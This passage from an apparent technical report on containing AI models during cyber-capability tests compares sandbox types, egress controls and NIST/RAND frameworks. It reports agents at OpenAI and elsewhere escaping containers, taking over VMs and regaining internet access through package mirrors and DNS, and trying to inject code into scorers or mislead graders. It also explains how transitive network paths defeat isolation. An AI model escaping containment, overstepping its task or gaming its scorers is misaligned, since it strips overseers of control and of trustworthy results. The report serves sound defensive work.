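AISI intends the protocol to support case-by-case decisions by technical leads, who know what the sandbox can withstand, and senior responsible owners, the British government's term for the people accountable for projects. This arrangement helps only if someone has to make a decision. Open internet access was the standard setting in AISI's cyber tests, so a team could apparently have it without justifying it.

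After the incident, AISI reversed that and said it would require teams to justify internet access. It also told evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it made changes. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it reports that it could resume most evaluation activity. Several teams had worked on its security and on how it makes risk decisions during evaluations, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI also introduced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. It describes this as a first phase, with more work to come.

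Other evaluators have no common rule on internet access. Irregular says the field urgently needs to discuss one.

### How NIST and RAND grade risk

NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. This fits model tests quite well, because the model's tools mostly determine how bad an incident could be, while its ability, missing safeguards and the number of runs mostly determine how likely one is.

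Describing the threat is harder. Under NIST's method, an assessor rates a hostile attacker's capability, intent and choice of targets, and rates accidents separately by how far their effects could spread. A model under test falls between the two because it may have an expert attacker's skill but no hostile intent. An assessor who rated its intent as low would therefore underestimate the risk. It is safer to treat the model as a highly skilled insider and assume it is hostile.

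The control baselines that accompany SP 800-53 start from the system that needs protecting. A US federal agency rates how much harm would follow if someone disclosed the system's information, altered it or made the system unavailable. The highest of those ratings (low, moderate or high) decides which set of controls the agency begins with. An evaluation sandbox could easily be rated low because its data is fictional, testers can rebuild it quickly and no customer depends on it, even though the model inside may be better at hacking than anyone on staff.

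The US research organisation RAND published a scale for protecting model weights in 2024, with five security levels. Each is defined by the attacker that the protection should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

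Testers could usefully define each protection level by the attacker it must stop, as RAND does. But RAND's attackers are trying to steal the weights, and controls against theft do not necessarily contain a model. A developer might protect its weights at SL4 and still have a test environment that the model can escape. RAND can also treat the attacker and the asset as separate, whereas in a capability test the model is both. A model that is better at hacking is therefore more valuable to steal and also harder to contain.

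RAND ranks attackers partly by the people, time and money they have, but these are poor guides to what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

### Three tests compared

Suppose a developer plans three tests of a new model whose predecessor was good at hacking. The settings below would be reasonable on AISI's three axes.

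| Test | Safeguards | Tools | Host isolation | Network | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only jailbreak test | On | None | Ordinary office security | Harness to model only | Technical lead |
| Coding task with a shell | On | Shell | A separate sandbox for each run | Off, with packages installed beforehand | Technical lead, plus the owner if anyone wants a connection |
| Exploit test | Off | Shell and attack tools | A virtual machine for each run | Off, with live monitoring | Technical lead and owner together |

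A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. Testers may send tens of thousands of prompts, but if the model has no tools, the extra runs barely raise the risk to outsiders. The records need more care, since they contain working jailbreaks and perhaps dangerous instructions. The scorer can also change the tier. If testers ask for malware and the scorer runs each reply to see whether it works, the test is no longer text-only. AISI's *Sandboxing* lists scorers that run arbitrary code among the components that may need an isolated environment.

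The coding task might only involve fixing a bug, but a shell gives the model a command line, through which it can do almost anything the machine allows. Restricting its other tools therefore achieves little, and the protection has to come from the host and network settings. The network setting is hard to keep strict because coding tasks constantly need new packages. OpenAI's trouble with its package store began with a spreadsheet task, so ordinary tasks with a shell belong in a middle tier.

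The exploit test needs attack tools and reduced refusals, so the developer can't lower risk by restricting either. It can still limit the number of runs at first, starting with a small batch and reading the transcripts before launching thousands. It should also check that the tasks can be solved, as AISI now does, because unsolved tasks played a part in what happened at OpenAI. If testers want internet access for realism, they should justify it separately. OpenAI now says that most evaluation does not need the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

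### Why a tier expires

A tier is a judgement about one model at one time. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

AI models' cyber abilities are improving quickly. AISI finds that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Recent open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Before April, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, an earlier and much easier AISI cyber range.

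Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI gave the network stronger defences and did not plant a route to the goal. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 runs that finished.

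AISI cautions that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding, and the router mistake put the models further inside than it had intended. These caveats are good reasons for an ordinary company not to assume that a public model could break into its network now. They reassure a developer much less, because a capability test also puts a model with its safeguards off inside the tester's own systems, sometimes with nobody watching. AISI also regards the result as a minimum, since a bigger budget or a better harness might improve it.

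The NCSC responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, Engadget reports. AISI's sandboxing toolkit dates from August 2025 and mainly addressed the risk that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. Its three axes still work, but a developer who used them to tier a test in 2025 should reassess the tier.

Isolation can also become less reliable over time. Engadget reports that OpenAI's own red-teaming agents, while testing its new safeguards, found flaws that let them escape from virtual machines. OpenAI has fixed those flaws, but new ones could make the "virtual machine" entry in the table above out of date.

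US federal agencies traditionally renewed a system's security authorisation at least every three years, or sooner after a significant change. Three years is far too long for a model test, but the rule about significant changes is a good fit. A developer should review its decision about protection whenever there is a new model, a new tool, a larger computing budget, a newly discovered flaw in the sandbox or an incident at another developer. Having the decision expire after a few months would also catch changes that nobody noticed.

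Developers should also write down what would justify loosening a control. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company has not explained what those safeguards would look like. Without a stated condition, commercial pressure could determine when training goes back online.

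## Isolating the code a model runs

Host isolation, the barrier between a model's code and the computer it runs on, failed more than once at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI, on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. On 19 July other agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container that ran the package store, and took over the machine underneath. Both times, the agents seem to have broken out of a container, the weakest of the common kinds of sandbox.

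### From containers to separate hardware

The kernel, the core program of an operating system, controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Other programs can reach these only through requests to the kernel, known as system calls. Anyone who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine, so the strength of a sandbox depends mostly on which kernel handles the requests from the model's code.

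An ordinary container is a group of programs with a restricted view of the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. It has its own files, process list and network settings. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. All the containers on a host share its kernel, so one exploitable flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets containers up, can expose the host and everything else on it. A careless setting can also expose them, even when the software has no flaw.

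gVisor, a Google project, adds an intercepting layer. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, answers most of the container's system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host. A flaw in gVisor would let an attacker act as that program on the host, where a filter still restricts it. The attacker would usually need a second flaw to go further.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives each sandbox its own kernel and uses processor features to isolate the sandbox from the host. The sandbox and the host share the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines, and a small program that simulates a few devices, such as a disk and a network card. If the model's code takes over the sandbox's kernel, it is still inside the virtual machine, but a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices could expose the host and every other sandbox on it.

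Full virtual machines separate the code in the same way as microVMs but simulate a complete computer, so they can run almost any operating system. A single flaw exposes as much as it would with a microVM, but a full virtual machine usually simulates more devices, so it has more code that could contain a flaw.

A test on separate hardware shares no kernel or hypervisor with anything else. A model that escapes controls only that computer, and to go further it has to cross a network or reach the system that manages the machines. Developers can get much of this benefit by running virtual machines on computers used only for tests.

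Testers can also put one kind of sandbox inside another. The NCSC advises treating hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unneeded privileges. An attacker then normally needs two different flaws to reach the host.

### Tests of models against containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models can break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks has a known weakness planted in it, ranging from bad settings to kernel flaws. Every container ran inside a virtual machine, with a flag hidden in the virtual machine outside the container, so a model that escaped its container was still confined. The models were told that escape was the goal.

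In the original runs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in about half their attempts but never on tasks in the two hardest groups. Many attempts cost around one dollar. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, although it had a budget 40 times larger. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

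These results don't show how well a fully patched, carefully configured container would perform, because every task included a weakness. But the easiest tasks used the kinds of mistakes found in hastily built test environments, and OpenAI's agents have also found previously unknown flaws.

The outer layer needs as much care as the inner one. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found and closed four unintended routes to the flag, two of which used default login details left in the virtual machine layer. AISI staff co-wrote the paper, so even sandboxing specialists can leave an opening in a layer they depend on.

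### Five sandbox products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that developers use to run code written by AI. They installed all five on the same physical server with their default settings and examined six properties, including what an attacker could reach, which flaws had become public and how quickly fixes arrived. They assumed an operator that runs hostile code on its own machines, a case from AISI's classification that fits a developer testing its own model well.

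The table gives the main results as of May 2026. "Attack routes" are 14 system features that past attacks on Linux or containers have used. "Flaws" are those published about the underlying engine in the previous 24 months, and the number in brackets is how many of them could let an attacker cross into the host.

| Product and engine | Type | Attack routes reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Flaws | Engine version |
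|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Intercepting kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| E2B, on Firecracker | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| Microsandbox, on libkrun | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Updated every one to three months |
| Daytona, on runc | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
| Arrakis, on Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |

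The column on attack routes makes microVMs look worse than they are. Code that reaches one of these features in a container is usually reaching the host's kernel, while in a microVM it is mostly reaching the sandbox's own kernel. Arrakis still has a weakness, because its default settings let code in the sandbox use the interface for creating more virtual machines, which gives an attacker many more options.

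Daytona's results are partly due to how it configures its containers. It runs them in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's standard filter on system calls, and operators cannot restore the filter without changing Daytona's code. A well-configured container would do better, but all four flaws in runc, the underlying engine, could let an attacker reach the host. Code in a runc container could also exploit flaws in the host's kernel. About 3,500 Linux kernel flaws became public over the same 24 months, compared with 11 for the five engines together.

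Daytona exposed the host's kernel version, its processor model and the serial numbers of its disks. These leaks matter more in a model test than in most uses of a sandbox. A kernel version helps an attacker choose a flaw to exploit, and hardware details could help a model work out whose machine it is on.

Libkrun's record of zero flaws is weak evidence that it is secure, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published research on its security and no sign that its developers use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to find errors. They therefore did not rank it on this point. Only gVisor and the Linux kernel have continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks only confirm that they compile. A serious flaw published in May 2026 was in a component that one of the 18 covers, and an outside researcher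 found it by hand.

Patching depended far more on the product than on the engine inside it. The makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always publish a flaw and its fix on the same day. gVisor's developers released their recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public. But Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases, two of which fixed serious flaws, and self-hosted E2B had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a serious flaw in Firecracker. An operator who chose either product for its strong type of isolation would have been running software with publicly known flaws. OpenAI's agents used this kind of gap on 19 July, exploiting a flaw that was already public.

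Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank the products overall, which seems right because no product did well on everything. gVisor is the only one they rate without reservations as resistant to escape, but it leaked two details about the host. The study has limits as a guide for model testers. It covers no full virtual machines or separate hardware, its version data will soon be out of date, and it deliberately leaves out attacks that use unpublished flaws, which a capable model may well try.

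### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

According to OpenAI, one of the agents that took over a virtual machine on 9 July then tried to reach the internet. The company's network controls blocked it until it got around them through the package store. The outer layers delayed the attack but relied on a supporting service that was easier to break than they were.

On 20 July OpenAI began requiring a microVM sandbox for everything that ran in the affected research environment. Its longer-term plan requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls around them. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these sandboxes can still reach. It now designs the environment assuming that an attacker may compromise any single machine or service.

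Moving to microVMs stops the code a model runs from reaching the host's kernel directly, which is a large improvement. Developers have to keep testing the new boundary, because OpenAI's red-teaming agents have already found ways out of virtual machines.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company has moved high-risk internal cyber tests to "more robust isolation", but does not name the technology. Anthropic is also using unreleased models to attack its own virtualisation software so that it can fix the flaws they find. It admits that its cyber tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside partners to run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox by default.

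Anthropic also searched recent transcripts of its internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside resources, although models had used various misconfigurations inside it. Stronger isolation would not have prevented the incidents at Irregular or AISI, where the internet connection was already open. For Anthropic, the change guards against the kind of failure that OpenAI had, which Anthropic had not found in its own tests.

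### What the NIST standards ask for

The weaknesses of containers were well known long before models could exploit them. NIST (2017) published SP 800-190, its guide to container security, nine years before the OpenAI incident. The risks it lists, which Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide* reproduces, include shared kernels, flaws in the software that runs containers, insecure settings and unrestricted network access from containers. All of these apply to a model test, and a developer could use the list unchanged.

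But the guide is mainly for organisations that run their own applications in containers, where the usual danger is that an outsider breaks into an application and then tries to get out of its container. Marchand and colleagues point out that an agent under test does not need to break in, because the tester lets it run code. One of the two barriers that protect an ordinary container is therefore missing from the start.

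SP 800-53 covers isolation in several controls. SC-39, process isolation, requires a system to keep running programs separate so that one cannot alter another's code. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-39 Mappings*, sandboxing and virtualisation are ways of isolating software that an organisation does not trust. Commercial operating systems already separate processes, so a developer could meet SC-39 with containers that a model could escape. *SC-39 Process Isolation* also gives an optional addition, hardware separation, which NIST considers generally harder to compromise than separation by software alone.

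SC-49 goes further and calls for hardware to enforce the boundary between whole security domains. It is the closest match for running dangerous tests on separate machines. CSF Tools' *SC-49* shows that the control is in none of NIST's baselines, including the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation that starts from a baseline will get hardware separation only if someone adds it.

### The malware laboratory

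Malware analysts are the closest precedent for model testers because they also run hostile code on purpose. They typically start a suspicious program in a virtual machine, record which files it changes and which addresses it tries to contact, and then restore the machine to a clean copy. Many laboratories keep these machines on a separate network and simulate the internet services that the program expects.

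SC-44 in SP 800-53 covers an automated version of this, the "detonation chamber", an isolated environment where an organisation can open email attachments, run suspicious programs and follow links to see whether they are malicious. Testers can borrow most of this practice directly, including the virtual machine, the clean restart after each run and the assumption that the code is hostile.

The comparison with detonation chambers fails when an attacker has time to adapt. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44* explains that NIST intends the chambers to identify malicious code quickly, not to serve as long-term environments for observing adversaries as they operate. A cyber test of a model gives a skilled attacker hours to work, and the tester learns more the longer the attacker keeps going.

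A malware sample is also fixed. It can use only the methods its author put in, so if it has no way out of a virtual machine, running it again will not create one. A model can examine the sandbox it is in, look for a new flaw and change its approach after each failure. Marchand and colleagues found that success rates rose steadily with the computing budget, and warn that a lack of escapes at one budget does not rule them out at a higher one.

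Developers also run a model many thousands of times, so it gets many chances to break through the same boundary. Restarting the sandboxes does not fully separate those attempts if the runs share a service. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had rebuilt the store two weeks before, but agents had since broken into it again. Testers therefore have to reset the supporting services as well as the sandboxes, or give each run its own services.

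Another difference is that a model test needs a constant exchange between the sandbox and the harness outside it. AISI acknowledged in 2025 that an agent might one day use this channel to attack its Inspect harness. OpenAI has since seen similar behavior from its models, which sometimes tried to inject malicious code into the scoring container or printed output designed to mislead the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

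Operating systems offer a better example than malware laboratories for this part of the problem. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user and the software around it to a kernel that checks every request. All four popular agent programs they examined enforced limits on file access at the same level of privilege as the part that processes input, so anyone who took over that part could bypass the limits. When testing an AI model, the software that runs commands, the scorer and the logs should likewise be beyond the reach of anything the model's code can take over.

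### Costs in speed, money and realism

Containers are popular because they start quickly, use little memory and run most software unchanged. Each virtual machine, by contrast, needs its own kernel and memory. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, E2B allocated about half a gigabyte to each sandbox by default, and Arrakis about 19 gigabytes. A thousand sandboxes running at once could therefore need between half a terabyte and 19 terabytes if they all used their full allocation. Developers can reduce this by giving each sandbox less memory or running fewer at once, but running fewer makes the test take longer, which matters when a testing company has two or three days for a job.

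Large developers can afford to use microVMs or gVisor. Marchand and colleagues note that the biggest cloud providers already use them to separate their customers' code. Separate hardware costs more because machines stand idle between tests, so it makes most sense for the few tests in which a model has attack tools and no safeguards.

Staff time may cost more than computing. Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber tests while it put the new measures in place, and paused higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a broader security effort that began in April, before the incidents came to light. Smaller evaluators cannot reassign that many engineers, but they can use ready-made tools, such as AISI's free plugin for running high-risk tests in full virtual machines, though someone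 still has to configure and update them.

gVisor's effect on realism depends on the task. Some programs fail inside it because it does not support every Linux feature. A task about attacking the Linux kernel would make little sense there because the model would be attacking gVisor's substitute for the kernel. gVisor also reports a kernel version with "gvisor" in the name, so a model that checks the version can tell it is in a sandbox.

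Virtual machines can make such tests more realistic. The tester chooses the virtual machine's kernel, so a task can include an old, vulnerable version while the host stays fully patched. With an ordinary container, the tester would have to run the vulnerable kernel on the host itself.

Even under strong isolation, a model can distort test results by crashing its own environment. In longer runs, Marchand and colleagues found that models sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it, and in some cases the virtual machine around it. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended with an unresponsive sandbox. The researchers counted crashes as failures because a crash would end a real attack and attract attention. But they could not tell whether scores on the harder tasks had levelled off because the models had reached their limit or because the sandboxes kept crashing. Testers trying to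 measure a model's maximum ability should therefore report crashes separately from ordinary failures.

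## Controlling network access

Most of the harm that test models did to outsiders in 2026 happened over a network connection. Egress control means deciding which network traffic may leave an environment. Irregular and AISI had little or no egress control in the tests that went wrong. OpenAI had some, but it failed through a service OpenAI had not treated as part of the boundary.

### Building the control in steps

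Testers start by blocking every outgoing connection, a policy called deny by default. The alternative, blocking only listed destinations, fails as soon as an agent tries an address that is not on the list. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during the security work it began in April. The block has to cover routes that administrators often forget, such as DNS lookups and IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. It also has to cover the developer's internal network, because a sandbox without internet access may still reach a colleague's server that has it.

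The next step is an allowlist, a short list of destinations that the sandbox may contact. Anthropic asks its outside testers to allow only the interface (API) through which their software reaches the model. A harness like Inspect contacts the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox may not need any allowed destinations. Many commercial model APIs offer a web search that runs on the provider's servers, so testers have to switch it off to keep the sandbox from reaching the internet indirectly through the API.

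Permitted traffic should then go through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. A simple firewall filters by address, but large hosting companies put thousands of websites behind the same few addresses, so allowing one site can allow many others. A proxy can check the name of the site and whether the request reads a page or sends data. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it first, which breaks some programs.

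The proxy also gives testers one place to record outbound traffic. AISI's security team discovered the July incident on the 28th, three days after the first unsanctioned action, when it noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

A proxy with loose rules gives little protection. OpenAI's central WebCache service let some research workloads read the web under common controls. According to OpenAI, on 26 May agents used it to create content on Hugging Face with login tokens that other people had exposed publicly. One agent set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service, and five minutes later an agent used the relay to run a Google search. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The May incident still shows why an allowlist should exclude any site that lets visitors run programs or store content, or at least limit agents to reading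 it. This rule would apply to many of the sites programmers use most.

A capable model may find a flaw in a proxy, so testers need a second barrier outside the sandbox, with its own deny-by-default rules. The second barrier helps only if one can fail without the other. If both share an administrator account or load their rules from the same file, a single stolen password or typing mistake can open both. OpenAI now has one layer at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster of machines. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company designed these controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give an attacker internet access.

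Finally, the rules have to be kept where the model's code cannot change them. An agent with full control of a machine can rewrite any firewall rules stored on it, so the second barrier should run on equipment that neither the workload nor its supporting services have permission to configure. OpenAI's new controls are meant to stop both workloads and compromised services from altering their own boundaries or opening new routes out.

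OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a cluster on 19 July, and might have been able to switch off any rule that the cluster's own software enforced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network and cloud perimeters that now cut the entire cluster off from the internet. Testers then also need to keep agents out of the cloud account that holds the perimeter rules. They should also make sure that traffic stops if a proxy or firewall crashes, since an agent may be able to crash it on purpose.

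### A transitive path as a small graph

Suppose a sandbox has no internet access but can install software from a package mirror, a local server that supplies copies of packages from a public software store. If the mirror does not have a package, it downloads it from the internet. Draw an arrow from one system to another wherever the first can open a connection to the second:

```
sandbox → package mirror → internet
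```

The sandbox can reach the internet in two steps, through a transitive path. A tester who checks only the sandbox's rules will find no arrow from the sandbox to the internet and may wrongly record the environment as offline. Confirming that it is offline requires checking whether any chain of arrows leads from the sandbox to the internet.

The same check works as a small calculation, which helps when there are too many systems to draw. Number the sandbox 1, the mirror 2 and the internet 3. Make a grid *A* with a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if system *i* can connect to system *j*, and a 0 otherwise:

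```
      to 1  2  3
from 1   0  1  0
from 2   0  0  1
from 3   0  0  0
```

The 0 in row 1, column 3 means there is no direct connection. Squaring the grid as a matrix counts the routes of exactly two steps. The new entry in row 1, column 3 is (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1, which counts the route through the mirror. With *n* systems, no route needs more than *n* − 1 steps, so a program can compute *A*, *A*² and so on up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹ and raise an alarm if that entry is above zero in any of them.

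A path in the graph gives an agent a way out only if the mirror also passes on something the agent has chosen. Mirrors do this in normal use, because the agent names a package and the mirror requests it from the public store. The flaws at OpenAI let agents send more than package names. OpenAI's package store had internet access only to download packages, but OpenAI explains that agents made it send any request they liked.

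Repairing the flaw but leaving the network path open only delays renewed access. After OpenAI put its repaired store back online on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents regained internet access less than two days later.

The more thorough repair is to fill the mirror in advance and then delete its arrow to the internet. Something still has to fetch the packages, so the graph gains a loader:

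```
sandbox → package mirror ← loader → internet
```

The middle arrow must point from the loader to the mirror, so that the loader can connect to the mirror but the mirror cannot connect to the loader. An agent that takes over the mirror then still has no connection to the outside. If an engineer later lets the mirror request missing packages from the loader, the arrow reverses and there is again a path from the sandbox to the outside. An agent in control of the mirror could also attack the loader the next time the loader connects, so it is safer to discard the mirror after each batch of runs than to refill it.

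The drawback is that testers have to predict what agents will need. Packages depend on other packages, and a copy of a whole public store takes many terabytes and starts going out of date immediately. A missing package can make a task impossible, which is also a security problem. Two of the OpenAI agents that misused the package store in May did so after failing to get files their tasks required.

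The other repair keeps the mirror online but puts a filtering gateway behind it:

```
sandbox → package mirror → gateway → internet
```

The gateway passes on only requests for named versions of named packages, and it checks each download against a known fingerprint of the file. The path still exists, but the agent can no longer choose what travels along it, except for a small amount of information it could send through its choice and timing of approved requests. An agent that takes over the mirror then needs a second flaw, in the gateway, to do more. The gateway should therefore be a different product from the mirror, with a different administrator account, and simple enough for someone to examine properly.

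| Design | What an agent gets by taking over the mirror | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror with live access | The whole internet | Almost none in advance |
| Live mirror behind a gateway | Approved packages only, unless the gateway also has a flaw | Someone has to approve every new package |
| Pre-filled offline mirror | No route to the internet | Predicting what tasks need, and stale packages |

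The offline mirror seems better for most cyber tests, because the testers wrote the tasks and can find out which packages they require. A gateway suits open-ended coding work, where agents keep needing packages that nobody expected. Neither design stops agents in different runs from leaving each other messages on a shared mirror. Testers can prevent this by giving each run its own mirror, or by making the shared one read-only, which works only if no agent takes it over.

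### Every supporting service is a possible route

Real test environments have many services that, like the mirror, could give a model a route to the internet. After July, OpenAI cut the number of connections its models might use to get online but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then had its own agents attack the remaining services. Nearly all of them had flaws that let the agents reach the internet to some degree. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors.

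The escape of 20 September went through another such service. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, attributes it to a misconfigured DNS resolver, the program that looks up internet names. A resolver that forwards unfamiliar names to public servers is a connection to the internet, though few people would think of a name lookup that way.

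The number of services matters because an agent needs a flaw in only one of them. Suppose an environment has ten services, and agents have a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one way out is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Cutting the services to three reduces it to 27%. Adding a second barrier that agents also have a 10% chance of defeating lowers those figures to 6.5% and 2.7%.

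These percentages are invented, and OpenAI's results suggest that 10% per service is far too low for its strongest models. As the true figure rises, relying on patching services one at a time makes less sense, and testers gain more from removing services and adding a barrier behind those that remain.

Testers can remove many of the services that a sandbox connects to. A machine outside the sandbox can collect the logs itself, so the sandbox needs no outbound connection to send them. A fixed list of names and addresses can replace DNS, since an offline test uses only a few. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), ASD advises testers to work out in advance how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access. Drawing the graph of connections is an easy way to begin.

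OpenAI has publicly gone furthest in controlling network access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of part of the web where models can search and browse without accessing live sites. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says its red-teaming agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They may still have found routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed them using. OpenAI also ran the exercise itself with its own models, so the result is encouraging but does not guarantee that the controls would stop other attackers.

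OpenAI says the work on its research environments brought "great cost and delays". After the July incident, it paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. On 18 August, many of those involving Astra, its most capable model family, had yet to move to the new environment.

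An air gap, meaning physical separation from any outside network, would cost even more. According to the Lowyat.NET article, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify this. His objection applies mainly to the large clusters that train models. The sandbox and targets for a single cyber test fit on a few servers, which testers can disconnect while the model runs elsewhere. Only the text passing between the model and the harness then has to cross the gap.

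### The dispute over internet access

Irregular is the main public defender of live internet access. It argues that real attackers rely on the internet, so a test without access is less realistic and may miss a risk that appears after release. A developer that underestimates its model could then release it with safeguards too weak for that risk. Irregular calls for "controlled" access, and only "at times". It has promised an open white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access.

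Anthropic has set the opposite default for organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards. Their sandboxes should have no internet access, and the testers should confirm this before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs a connection, Anthropic and the evaluator first decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model acts outside its declared scope.

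Both companies therefore accept that some tests need the internet, but Irregular's account suggests that few testers could meet Anthropic's condition. The model is supposed to attack things in a cyber test, so existing monitoring tools also flag most of its legitimate actions. A monitor that cannot distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones cannot halt the forbidden ones in time. Irregular's incidents were also rare and usually came after hundreds of steps.

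In practice, Irregular has been stricter than its argument suggests. *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that by 7 August the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that making sure models cannot get online during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". That is a fair criticism of tests that customers believed were offline, but it does not address the point about realism.

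AISI's approach now falls between those of the two companies. Teams can still request access but must justify it, and the changes AISI announced in October added live monitoring. This combination is close to what Anthropic asks for, although AISI will face the same problem of telling the attacks apart.

OpenAI sorts its workloads by risk. High-risk and untrusted workloads get no direct or transitive internet access. At most, they can use a service that supplies stored pages. OpenAI may allow other workloads to fetch live pages, with approval case by case. It applies its strictest safeguards to all cyber-related work, so the tests with the strongest case for realistic conditions get the least access.

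How much realism a test loses without live internet access depends on what an attacker would use the internet for. Testers can easily copy documentation, published attack code and standard tools in advance, and they can put a server for receiving stolen data inside the range. A model doesn't need live access to research a fictional target, because the internet has no true information about it and a real company may have the same name. Irregular's prompts gave the model the internal addresses of its simulated target, so it didn't need to look for the company on the internet if the run went as intended.

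Deceiving people is harder to simulate, but it is also the activity for which live access is least acceptable, as AISI learned when Mythos 5 pressured a real software maintainer. The main legitimate loss from removing live access is recent or unexpected information, such as a tool released last week that nobody thought to copy.

An offline test gives stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy offline in every run, so a network connection could not have raised its success rate. When a model fails offline, testers cannot be sure whether it lacked the ability or the information. They could therefore run every test offline first and read the transcripts of the failures. If an agent got stuck because it lacked a particular document or tool, testers can add it to the offline copy and run the test again. Live access is worth considering only for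 the remaining cases, which may be very few.

### Boundary protection, zero trust and laboratory networks

Most of these steps have counterparts in NIST's SP 800-53. Its boundary protection control, SC-7, requires an organisation to monitor and control traffic at a system's outer edge and at important points inside it, and to connect to outside networks only through managed points such as gateways and firewalls. Optional additions include blocking traffic by default, using proxies for outgoing traffic and keeping the boundary secure if a protective device fails.

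An organisation's baseline depends on how it rates the system's impact. The moderate and high baselines include deny by default and proxies, but the low baseline does not. An agency could easily rate an evaluation sandbox as low-impact, so the sandbox might lack the most basic step in egress control. Another addition, which calls for measures against data theft and regular tests of those measures, is in none of the baselines.

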